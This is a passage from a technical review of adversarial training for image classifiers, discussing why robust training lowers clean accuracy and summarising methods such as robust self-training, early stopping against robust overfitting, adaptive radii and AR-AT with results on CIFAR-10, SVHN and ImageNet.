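- The other attack may change how the image looks. The network learns a blend of its predictions for the original image and for a version altered further in the same direction.

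Addepalli and colleagues also trained a version without either relaxation, so predictions had to be constant everywhere up to 16/255. The full method had higher clean accuracy than this version (80.2% against 77.2%) and was slightly more robust at 8/255 (51.4% against 50.5%), but it was less robust at 16/255 (22.7% against 24.9%). Requiring constant predictions on images that may have changed class therefore seems to lower clean accuracy by about three points at 16/255. Such images should be much rarer at 8/255, so the mismatch can explain little of the accuracy that adversarial training loses on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

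### Small rotations and shifts

Requiring constant predictions should reduce clean accuracy less if every change in the perturbation set keeps the class. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, studied rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Their theory divides images into non-overlapping sets, each containing the slightly rotated and shifted versions of one picture. They prove that if the class probabilities are the same throughout each set, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss, so there is no trade-off between the two for a flexible enough model with unlimited data.

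Perturbation balls lack this structure because they overlap, so a constant prediction in one ball constrains the prediction in the next. The practical version of the method does not fully have it either. Nobody knows where a training image lies within its set, so the search rotates the image by up to 30 degrees either way, and a digit that already leans by 20 degrees may end up leaning by 50.

The table shows accuracy on unmodified test images and accuracy under the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift. In most rows, training uses the worst of ten random transformations of each image. The penalties apply to the difference between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images.

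| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| One random transformation | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, KL penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Worst of ten, squared-difference penalty | 96.5% | 92.6% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
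| Originals and worst of ten, no penalty | 96.6% | 88.8% | 93.4% | 68.1% |

On SVHN, the squared-difference penalty raised clean accuracy by about one point over standard training. House numbers appear at many angles, so a network that ignores small rotations should also do better on unmodified images. Random transformations alone lowered clean accuracy to 94.0%, but adding the penalty raised it to 96.1%.

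On CIFAR-10, both penalties lowered clean accuracy by more than one percentage point. Under the theorem, this loss would not occur with unlimited data, so the likely causes are limited data, the network or the training procedure. Training on both the original and transformed images without a penalty avoided the loss and raised clean accuracy to 93.4%, but worst-case accuracy was about nine points lower than with the penalties.

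### Perturbation sets that depend on the image

Rotations and shifts are easy to list, but most harmless changes are not. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, use the training data to estimate which changes are dangerous for a particular image. Their measure, projected displacement, compares a change δ with the directions from image x to training images x̃ of other classes:

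threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of (δ · u) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂)

Here u is the direction from x to x̃, scaled to length 1, and negative values count as zero. Moving halfway towards any of these images gives a threat of at least 1. Noise or blur may change many pixels a lot without moving the image far towards any other class, so the threat can be low. For ImageNet, the method uses 50 representative images from each class.

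Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Many of these changes were as large under the ℓ∞ norm as replacing a photograph with one from another class. Projected displacement and DreamSim both separated most of the corruptions from such replacements. DreamSim measures distance with a neural network trained on people's judgements of similarity, and attackers can fool learned distances of this kind. Replacing the whole photograph is an easy case, so the comparison does not show whether either measure would catch a small edit that turns a 3 into a 5.

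In theory, an exact version of the measure removes the conflict between constancy and correctness. It uses the distance from x to the true class boundary in each direction, so any perturbation that changes the true class has a threat of at least 1. A perfect classifier is therefore constant for all perturbations with a threat below 1. But calculating this version requires knowing where the true class changes, which is the same obstacle as in the proof about aligned distances.

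The practical version raised the measured robustness of existing ImageNet networks. When Muthukumar and colleagues adjusted ordinary ℓ∞ attacks of 16/255 to keep the threat low, the best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. These gains do not show that the original attacks had changed the true class, because the test, as printed, also limits the threat to 16/255, far below the value of 1 that marks a possible change of class. Muthukumar and colleagues also note that attacks designed for the new set, rather than adjusted to fit it afterwards, would often lower the figures.

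## The loss of clean accuracy that comes from limited data

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when the true class never changes inside a perturbation ball. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that labelled 100% of its training images correctly, with and without an attack. Its clean accuracy on test images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a network with standard training, which had also labelled all the unmodified training images correctly. The 7.9-point loss appeared only on new images, since clean and robust accuracy did not conflict on the training images.

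### A staircase learned from two steps

To explain this, Raghunathan and colleagues built a problem in which the true function is constant in every ball. The model predicts a number instead of a class, so its clean error is the average squared difference from the target.

- Most inputs are whole numbers: 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few lie a small distance ε to either side of one.
- The target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, with some random noise added.
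- Each ball contains a whole number and the two points beside it, so no two balls overlap.

The true function is a staircase. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, trained to fit the data while bending as little as possible.

Suppose there is no noise, ε is 0.1, and the training set contains only the inputs 0 and 1.

1. Standard training needs a curve through (0, 0) and (1, 1). The one that bends least is the straight line y = x, which also gives the right answers at 2 and 3. It is slightly wrong at 1.1, but such inputs are rare.
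2. Robust training needs a curve that equals 0 at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and 1 at 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The one that bends least is almost flat when it leaves the last of these points, with a slope of 0.03.
3. Beyond that point the curve continues in a straight line, so it predicts 1.03 at x = 2 and 1.06 at x = 3. The squared errors are 0.94 and 3.8.

The staircase meets every requirement that robust training placed on the curve. These requirements rule out many wrong functions, including the straight line, but the simplest function left is a worse guess than the line about the steps that the training data does not cover.

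In simulations by Raghunathan and colleagues, five steps were common and the rest were rare. With 40 samples, the robust curve had a higher clean error than the standard one. With 25,000 samples, the training set included every step, and the robust curve had the lower error because being constant around each whole number made it more accurate at the rare inputs there. The training loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and a failure of optimisation cannot explain the result.

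Requiring constant predictions did no harm when the researchers made the true function flat. The simplest curve was then also the correct one, and the requirement made the model less sensitive to noise in the targets. On MNIST, adversarial training similarly lowered the clean error, most of all when there were few training images.

### How correct extra data can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive the exact condition for this kind of harm in a linear model, which outputs a weighted sum of three input values. If several sets of weights fit the data, training picks the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

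Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1). Training on a single input, (0, 0, 1), with the target 1 gives the weights (0, 0, 1). If a second input, (1, 1, 0), is added with its correct target, also 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and training gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was already right, is now wrong.

The effect on clean error depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Call the average squares of the first two input values λ₁ and λ₂, and suppose that the values are uncorrelated. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 10, the original clean error is 1 × 1² = 1. After adding the correct example, it is 1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75. In general, if the first two true weights θ₁ and θ₂ have a positive sum, the extra example raises the clean error when

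λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂)

The same happens in the staircase example. Fitting the small flat steps makes the fit of the overall slope worse, and most of the variation in the inputs lies along that slope. The loss of clean accuracy disappears if the data determine every weight, or if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

### Robust self-training

In both examples, standard training makes a good guess where robust training makes a bad one. Robust self-training combines them, using extra inputs that have no labels:

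1. Train a standard model on the labelled inputs, and use its predictions to label the unlabelled ones.
2. Train a robust model on all the inputs, treating these predictions as labels.

Suppose the staircase has unlabelled inputs at 2 and 3. Their labels from the straight line are 2 and 3, and robust training then fits a step at each. In the simulations, adding 1,000 unlabelled inputs brought the clean error close to that of standard training and also made the curve more robust.

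For linear models without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method never raises the clean error above that of the standard model, given unlimited unlabelled inputs. The robust error then equals the clean error. Among the weights that fit the labelled data and keep predictions constant in every ball, the method picks those whose predictions differ least from the standard model's on typical inputs. The true weights also meet these requirements, so moving from the standard model to the nearest weights that meet them cannot increase the distance from the true weights. In the three-weight example, the method gives (0.91, 0.09, 1) and cuts the clean error from 2.75 to 0.09.

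The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a 20-step attack. The extra data are 500,000 unlabelled photographs from Tiny Images, a larger collection.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
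| Constancy only on extra images | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost. But the extra images also helped standard training, so it is fairer to compare robust self-training with standard self-training, which reached 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard training was then 4.6 points, down from 7.9 without the extra images.

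The labels on the extra images mattered. A method related to virtual adversarial training, which used these images only to train for locally constant predictions, had lower clean accuracy than TRADES trained without any extra data. As in the staircase example, the predictions need to be based on a good guess at the right answer as well as being locally constant.

For rotations and shifts, robust training had already raised clean accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further, to 95.8%.

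### Slope and generalisation in trained networks

Yang and colleagues, whose distance measurements suggest that an accurate and robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10, also studied why training does not find it. They measured the slope of each network by searching the ball around each test image x for the point x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

Here f(x) is the list of the network's outputs, one per class. The result is averaged over the test images. The search took only ten gradient steps, so the true slopes may be higher.

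The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a radius of 0.031. Each generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Slope | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Input-gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 | 14.2 points | 3.9 points |
| Local linearity | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 | 8.6 points | 4.5 points |
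| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 | 16.3 points | 49.9 points |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 | 14.8 points | 44.6 points |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22 | 14.2 points | 47.7 points |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 | 14.5 points | 42.7 points |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of its training images but fewer than half of the test images. Its clean accuracy on the training images was 99.8%, so nearly all of its errors on clean test images were also failures to generalise.

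A low slope is not enough for robustness. The gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 produced almost the same slope, yet TRADES was twice as accurate under attack. Further smoothing brought smaller and smaller gains. Raising β from 3 to 6 cut the slope by about 40%, raised robust accuracy by two points and lowered clean accuracy by one. With a small network on MNIST, raising β from 1 to 6 cut the slope from 9.7 to 2.9 but lowered clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5% and robust accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. That network no longer fitted all of its training images, so the constraint had become too strong for it.

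Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the robust gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Clean accuracy barely changed, and the slope fell from 13 to 8. For adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2%, but robust accuracy fell slightly and the slope rose from 26 to 32. The gains were more consistent on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where adversarial training with dropout improved in both clean accuracy, from 91.7% to 93.1%, and robust accuracy, from 54.2% to 57.9%.

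These figures date from 2020, and the ten-step attack is weak by current standards, so the robust accuracies are probably too high. A stronger attack would not affect the clean accuracies or the clean gaps.

### A task that needs exponentially many examples

The staircase shows that robust training can need more data than standard training. Prach and Lampert prove that the difference can be enormous. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class tasks in which a perfect robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but no algorithm can learn a useful robust one. The construction for n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, goes as follows:

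1. Each input has 23 values (log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7).
2. The first 22 values are each +1 or −1 at random, which gives about 4.2 million combinations.
3. A fixed rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each combination, without any pattern.
4. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

Reading the sign of the last value gives 100% clean accuracy, but an attacker can set that value to zero with a change of size δ. The label can also be looked up from the signs of the first 22 values, and a classifier with the complete rule for doing so resists every change with an ℓ2 length below 1. However, that rule has to be learned one combination of signs at a time, and the training data contains at most 1.2% of the combinations. When the last value is set to zero, the learner can only guess the label for the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Each further dimension doubles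 the number of examples it needs.

Photographs are much less arbitrary than this rule, so the theorem describes a worst case. In its survey of earlier work, *Does Order Matter* (2026) makes the related point that guarantees of robust generalisation must get worse with dimension unless the data have additional structure.

Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are always enough. Suppose all input values lie between 0 and 1, and some classifier is robust within an ℓ∞ distance δ of every input. Then a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2, given

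n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

training examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The proof divides the space into boxes with sides of length δ:

1. The robust classifier gives every point within δ of an input the same label as that input. The regions of radius δ around two inputs of different classes therefore cannot overlap, so the inputs must be at least 2δ apart.
2. With this many examples, at least 99% of test inputs share a box with a training example, which is therefore within δ and has the same class.
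3. After an attack of size δ/2, that example is at most 1.5δ away, and every example of another class is at least 1.5δ away. The nearest neighbour still gives the right label.

The formula would require a 3,074-digit number of images if δ were 0.106, which is half the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes. Real photographs fill far less of the space. Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28 from how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows. Even so, it would take around 10³¹ images to bring typical neighbours within an ℓ2 distance of about 1. Neural networks need far fewer because they do not rely on nearby examples alone.

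### Data size and weak directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested how the amount of training data affects the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller ones to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less.

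They also used principal component analysis to look for weak but informative directions, like the last value in their construction. This method describes each image by its position along 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The researchers kept only some of these directions and trained new networks on the results.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Standard network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified (training images) | 1-Lipschitz network, certified (test images) |
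|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The directions from 513 onwards contain only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network can use them to classify 85% of test images. A robust network cannot rely on them because a small perturbation can overwrite them. Combining these weak directions with the 16 strongest gives a dataset that resembles the construction in the theorem. A robust network can fit many of the training images using the strong directions, but it does not generalise well from them.

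Removing the weak directions accounts for only a little of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose. A standard network still reaches 91% without them, three points less than with all the directions. But some of the first 512 directions may also be too weak for robust use, so the loss from weak directions could be larger.

Prach and Lampert also rule out limited network capacity and the special layers as explanations. Their 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly, with certificates at a radius as large as 1, but did much worse on test images. The same architecture, special layers included, reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one setting of the loss, and 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with another.

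### Robust overfitting

Limited data also affects how long adversarial training should run. Standard networks usually keep improving, or at least do not get worse, after fitting their training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks can lose robust accuracy on test images as training continues, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the hundredth pass over the data, when the schedule cut the size of the parameter updates tenfold. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although robust accuracy on the training images was still rising.

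Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, and only on new images. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, a network learns to resist only a weak attack. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on four datasets, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and with TRADES as well as adversarial training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that it is milder at a radius of 2/255 than at larger radii.

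The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and this recovered almost all of the peak accuracy. With early stopping alone, ordinary adversarial training matched TRADES. Penalties on the weights, cutting patches out of images and blending pairs of images did not improve significantly on early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by a standard network did improve on it significantly, and raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network from 53.3% to 59.8%.

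Robust overfitting does not explain the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy declined, so stopping early does not restore the lost clean accuracy. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 63.0% to an average of 49.5%, but it varied widely between the last few passes over the training data.

### Images that a network can only memorise

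Recent work traces the decline to training images that a network cannot learn robustly and eventually memorises. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks for each of several designs, using six training methods and ten random starts. They listed the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 networks of a design got wrong at their peak robust accuracy. Of the 50,000 training images, the list contained 8,979 for the smallest design, MobileNet-V2, and 1,559 for the largest, a wide residual network. Lee and Chung conclude that the images are not simply mislabelled, since larger networks can learn many of them. But larger networks may also have memorised more images by the time they peak, which would shorten the list.

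Lee and Chung explain the damage with a model of a two-layer network. Most images contain a robust feature that the network can learn, and a few contain one that it cannot represent. Once the network has learned the first feature, the images that contain it barely affect training. The remaining images still have a high loss, which the network can lower only by fitting their random noise. An attacker can then use the memorised noise against new images. Lee and Chung prove that the robust error approaches zero without the unlearnable images, but stays at about one half or higher with even a few of them.

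The experiments used distillation, in which a student network learns from a robust teacher network's probabilities instead of fixed labels. The student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points between its peak and the end of training when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain about them. The two teachers also differed in size and training data, but across a larger set of teachers, greater uncertainty about these images was also correlated with more robust students.

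*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking the 10,000 hardest training images. Robust accuracy on these images began to rise at the hundredth pass, just as robust accuracy on the test images began to fall. Accuracy on the easiest images did not change. The effect grew with the attack radius.

A simple calculation shows why an attack makes hard images so influential. In a two-class model, an example's influence on the parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. An attack that lowers the score by 1 raises 1 − p from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy example with a score of 5, and from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard example with a score of 1.

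Removing the hard images after the hundredth pass improved robust accuracy more than the same step improved clean accuracy in standard training. This complicates the case for more data, because training on less data worked better. A network may learn only the noise in an isolated hard image, but it could learn a usable feature from many similar images. Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and soften each one's label in proportion to its difficulty.

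### Limited data or the wrong target

Constancy could also lower clean accuracy because it is the wrong target, for example when the true class or its probabilities change inside the ball. More data would not remove that loss. The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart is to train standard and robust networks on ever larger datasets. The gap in clean accuracy should shrink to zero if limited data is responsible, and level off above zero if the target is wrong.

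More data has narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but has not closed it. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with radii from 1/255 to 4/255, and found that the gap shrank as the data grew. They extrapolate that it would eventually disappear. However, a gap that levelled off at two percentage points would look much the same over these dataset sizes, and the usual radius is at least twice as large. In their later work, 500,000 extra images reduced the gap at 8/255 to 4.6 percentage points, but an imperfect network had labelled those images.

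Limited data could still cause the gap even if the gap grows as data is added. Yifei Min, Lin Chen and Amin Karbasi showed in a simplified problem that, with a weak attacker, the gap can first widen and then close as the training set grows. CIFAR-10 may behave similarly, since Raghunathan and colleagues mention that robust networks can be slightly more accurate than standard ones when the training set is 500 times smaller than usual, or about 100 images.

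The test images that a robust network gets wrong can help show whether its loss of clean accuracy comes from limited data or from a wrong target. High accuracy on the training images is less informative, because a flexible network can fit almost any set of images that lie far enough apart. If limited data is the cause, the errors should mainly be on unusual images of an obvious class, far from any similar training image. A wrong target should mainly affect ambiguous images, which people label differently or would relabel after a small change. Prach and Lampert offer some evidence for limited data. Their robust networks did better on test images that had a training image nearby, as measured by the angle between images.

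Memorisation fits the evidence on robust overfitting better than over-smoothing does. Pang and colleagues suggested that robust overfitting might come from over-smoothing, in which a model's predictions become flatter than the true probabilities. That effect would not depend on the number of images, but Rice and colleagues saw no severe decline after adding the 500,000 extra images.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, limited data is therefore the better explanation for most of the lost clean accuracy. People rarely see the class change at that radius, nearly all the errors appear only on new images, and extra data recovers more than half of the original loss. Network size matters too, because more images help only if the network is large enough to learn robust features from them. At 16/255, where some photographs begin to resemble another class, more data could not remove the whole loss.

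## Methods that relax local constancy to recover clean accuracy

Adversarial training requires one network to give the right answer throughout a ball of the same radius around every training image. Researchers have tried to recover clean accuracy by changing the radius, letting the internal features vary within the ball, or adding a second network trained in the standard way. On CIFAR-10, these changes usually raise clean accuracy by up to five percentage points. The largest gains have come from keeping the constraint and training on far more images.

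### A different radius for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images and needlessly small for others. In one of their examples, the ball around a training image of a bird contains an image that looks like a deer. They therefore give each image xᵢ its own radius εᵢ:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

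Ideally, εᵢ would be as large as possible without the ball reaching another class. Nobody knows that distance, so the method estimates it from the network's own mistakes:

1. Use the same radius for every image during the first passes over the data, usually ten. An untrained network would fail every attack, and all the radii would shrink.
2. After that, attack each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still gives the right label, increase the radius.
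3. If the network fails, attack again at the current radius. Keep this radius if the network now succeeds, and reduce it otherwise.
4. Average the result with the old radius, so that it changes gradually.
5. Train on the image attacked at its new radius, or on the unmodified image if the network mislabels it.

The table compares this method with a fixed radius, using a 1,000-step attack. The attack radius is 8/255 for CIFAR and 16/255 for ImageNet.

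| Data and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, adaptive | Attacked, fixed radius | Attacked, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR datasets with fixed radii from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive method gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. They report no such comparison for ImageNet, where the adaptive network was more accurate than the fixed-radius one under attacks of up to 8/255 but less accurate at 12/255 and 16/255. We might expect the same pattern from training with a smaller fixed radius.

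The method measures the distance to the network's decision boundary, which may be far from the point where the true class changes. An unusual but clear picture of a bird can therefore get a small radius because it is hard for the network to classify. Still, the images with the smallest radii did tend to look ambiguous.

The 1.7-point gain in robust accuracy for the wide network on CIFAR-10 is also uncertain. When the attacks came from a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%. The direct attack may have become less effective without the network becoming more robust.

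Other methods also treat images near the decision boundary differently from the rest. MMA training adapts the radius to each image's distance from the boundary, while GAIRAT and MAIL give more weight to images close to it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, collected published CIFAR-10 results for all three with the same small network design. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.2% for MMA, 37.7% for GAIRAT and 39.6% for MAIL, compared with 49.9% for adversarial training with averaged parameters. Only MMA had higher clean accuracy than this baseline, at 85.5% against 83.5%.

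### Helper examples that limit the margin

In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further away than necessary in some directions. They designed helper-based adversarial training to prevent this.

Suppose an attack of size 8/255 changes a cat image by δ, and a network with standard training calls the result a dog. The method doubles the change to 16/255 and trains the robust network to call this helper example a dog. As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) explains, this adds a term to TRADES. The objective becomes

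L(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) + γ · L(f(x + 2δ), ỹ)

where ỹ is the standard network's label for x + δ, and γ is the weight of the new term. The prediction should stay constant up to a distance of ε in the attacked direction but may change before 2ε.

Most helper examples would still look like a cat to a person, so the label "dog" is usually wrong. Training on that label may still help because standard networks get much of their accuracy from weak features that an attacker can overwrite. The robust network learns from the helper examples that a large enough change in those features indicates another class, so it can still use those features when nobody is attacking.

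The gains hold under AutoAttack. The RobustBench leaderboard lists networks trained with and without helper examples, each using a million generated images. With helper examples, a small network's clean accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.9% and its robust accuracy from 56.7% to 57.1%. A larger network's clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.2% and its robust accuracy from 60.7% to 61.0%. The networks in each pair share a design but come from different research groups, so other training choices may account for part of the difference.

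### Features that change in step with the input

Wang and colleagues still require the label to stay constant but argue that the internal features should change. They start from an experiment on CIFAR-10, in which they identified training images that the network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual radius. Attacking these boundary images at 0.8/255 during training, or leaving them unmodified, hardly affected the final network's robust accuracy. The 0.8/255 attack also raised clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

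Wang and colleagues conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary images add noise and complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything useful. Alternatively, the network may be unable to learn to resist these attacks, in which case little is lost by not training on them. This would fit the earlier evidence that training on images a network cannot learn robustly can hurt more than it helps.

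They then define robust alignment as a condition on the features h in every layer. If Δ is the change made by the attack, then for every μ between 0 and 1,

h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) )

When the input is halfway to the attacked image, its features should have moved half of the total distance. This condition rules out sudden or curved changes in the features, much as local linearity regularisation does for the loss. Wang and colleagues present it as an alternative to making a network respond to different inputs as if they were the same, but exactly constant features also satisfy it, because both sides of the equation are then zero.

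In practice, they train with an interpolation penalty:

1. Crop or flip the same training picture in two random ways, giving ẋ and ẍ.
2. Attack each version, giving ẋ′ and ẍ′.
3. Blend the attacked versions with a random weight λ.
4. Penalise the difference between the prediction for this blend and the same blend of the predictions for ẋ and ẍ.

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for one version of an image and 80% for the other, the target for the point halfway between the two attacked versions is 85%. The method resembles virtual mixup, but it blends two images of the same object, so the blend does not cross from one class to another.

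Wang and colleagues also prove that the penalty acts on second and higher derivatives, so it does not penalise linear changes. The proof assumes that networks are infinitely smooth and that the size of the attack shrinks to zero. It therefore applies to the line between the two crops and has little bearing on a ball of radius 8/255.

The full method combines this penalty with weaker attacks on boundary images. The table shows accuracy on unmodified images and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

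| Data and network | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, robust alignment | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, robust alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 87.5% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 60.0% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

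Robust accuracy rose slightly in every case, but clean accuracy rose only for the smaller network. An earlier method, which trains the network to make matching predictions on the attacked versions of two crops, reached 83.4% clean and 47.7% robust accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The differences from robust alignment are about as large as the variation between runs. Adding robust alignment to ReBAT, a stronger training method, raised clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 51.7%.

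### Constant features, trained differently

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, want an image and its attacked version to have the same features. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to how training usually pursues this goal. Their starting point adds a feature penalty to the classification losses on both images:

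α · L(f(x′), y) + β · L(f(x), y) + γ · distance(z, z′)

Here z and z′ are the features of the original image x and the attacked image x′. Training can reduce the distance between them by moving z′ towards z, which repairs the damage from the attack, or by moving z towards z′, which makes the features of the original image worse. Waseda and colleagues found that the feature penalty and the classification losses pushed more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposite directions.

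They made three changes:

- They treat z as a fixed target, as virtual adversarial training does with predictions, so the penalty moves only z′.
- They use separate batch normalisation for original and attacked images during training. Batch normalisation rescales features using their average and spread, which differ between the two kinds of image. At test time, the network uses only the version for attacked images.
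- They add a small network that predicts z from z′, and apply the penalty to its output. This makes training more stable.

The table shows the effect of these changes with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 82.9% | 46.5% |
| Fixed target only | 82.5% | 45.2% |
| Separate normalisation only | 84.4% | 48.0% |
| Fixed target and separate normalisation | 85.5% | 49.3% |
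| All three changes | 87.2% | 49.3% |

The fixed target helped this network only when combined with separate normalisation. Waseda and colleagues explain that fixing z weakens the penalty, so the features of original and attacked images differ more, and shared normalisation then suits neither set.

The complete method, AR-AT, also applies the penalty to several layers and automatically adjusts the weights of the classification losses. With the same design, it reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

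Waseda and colleagues want a network's features to stay the same under a harmless change, while Wang and colleagues want the features to reflect it. The accuracy results favour AR-AT. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was about four points higher than that of robust alignment, and its robust accuracy was one point higher. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was nine points higher (67.5% against 58.5%), but its robust accuracy was about two points lower. Wang and colleagues rank methods on CIFAR-100 by the average of clean and robust accuracy. Robust alignment scores 42.1%, ahead of the nine related methods they list, but AR-AT is not among them and would score 45.4%. The training code differed, so small differences mean little.

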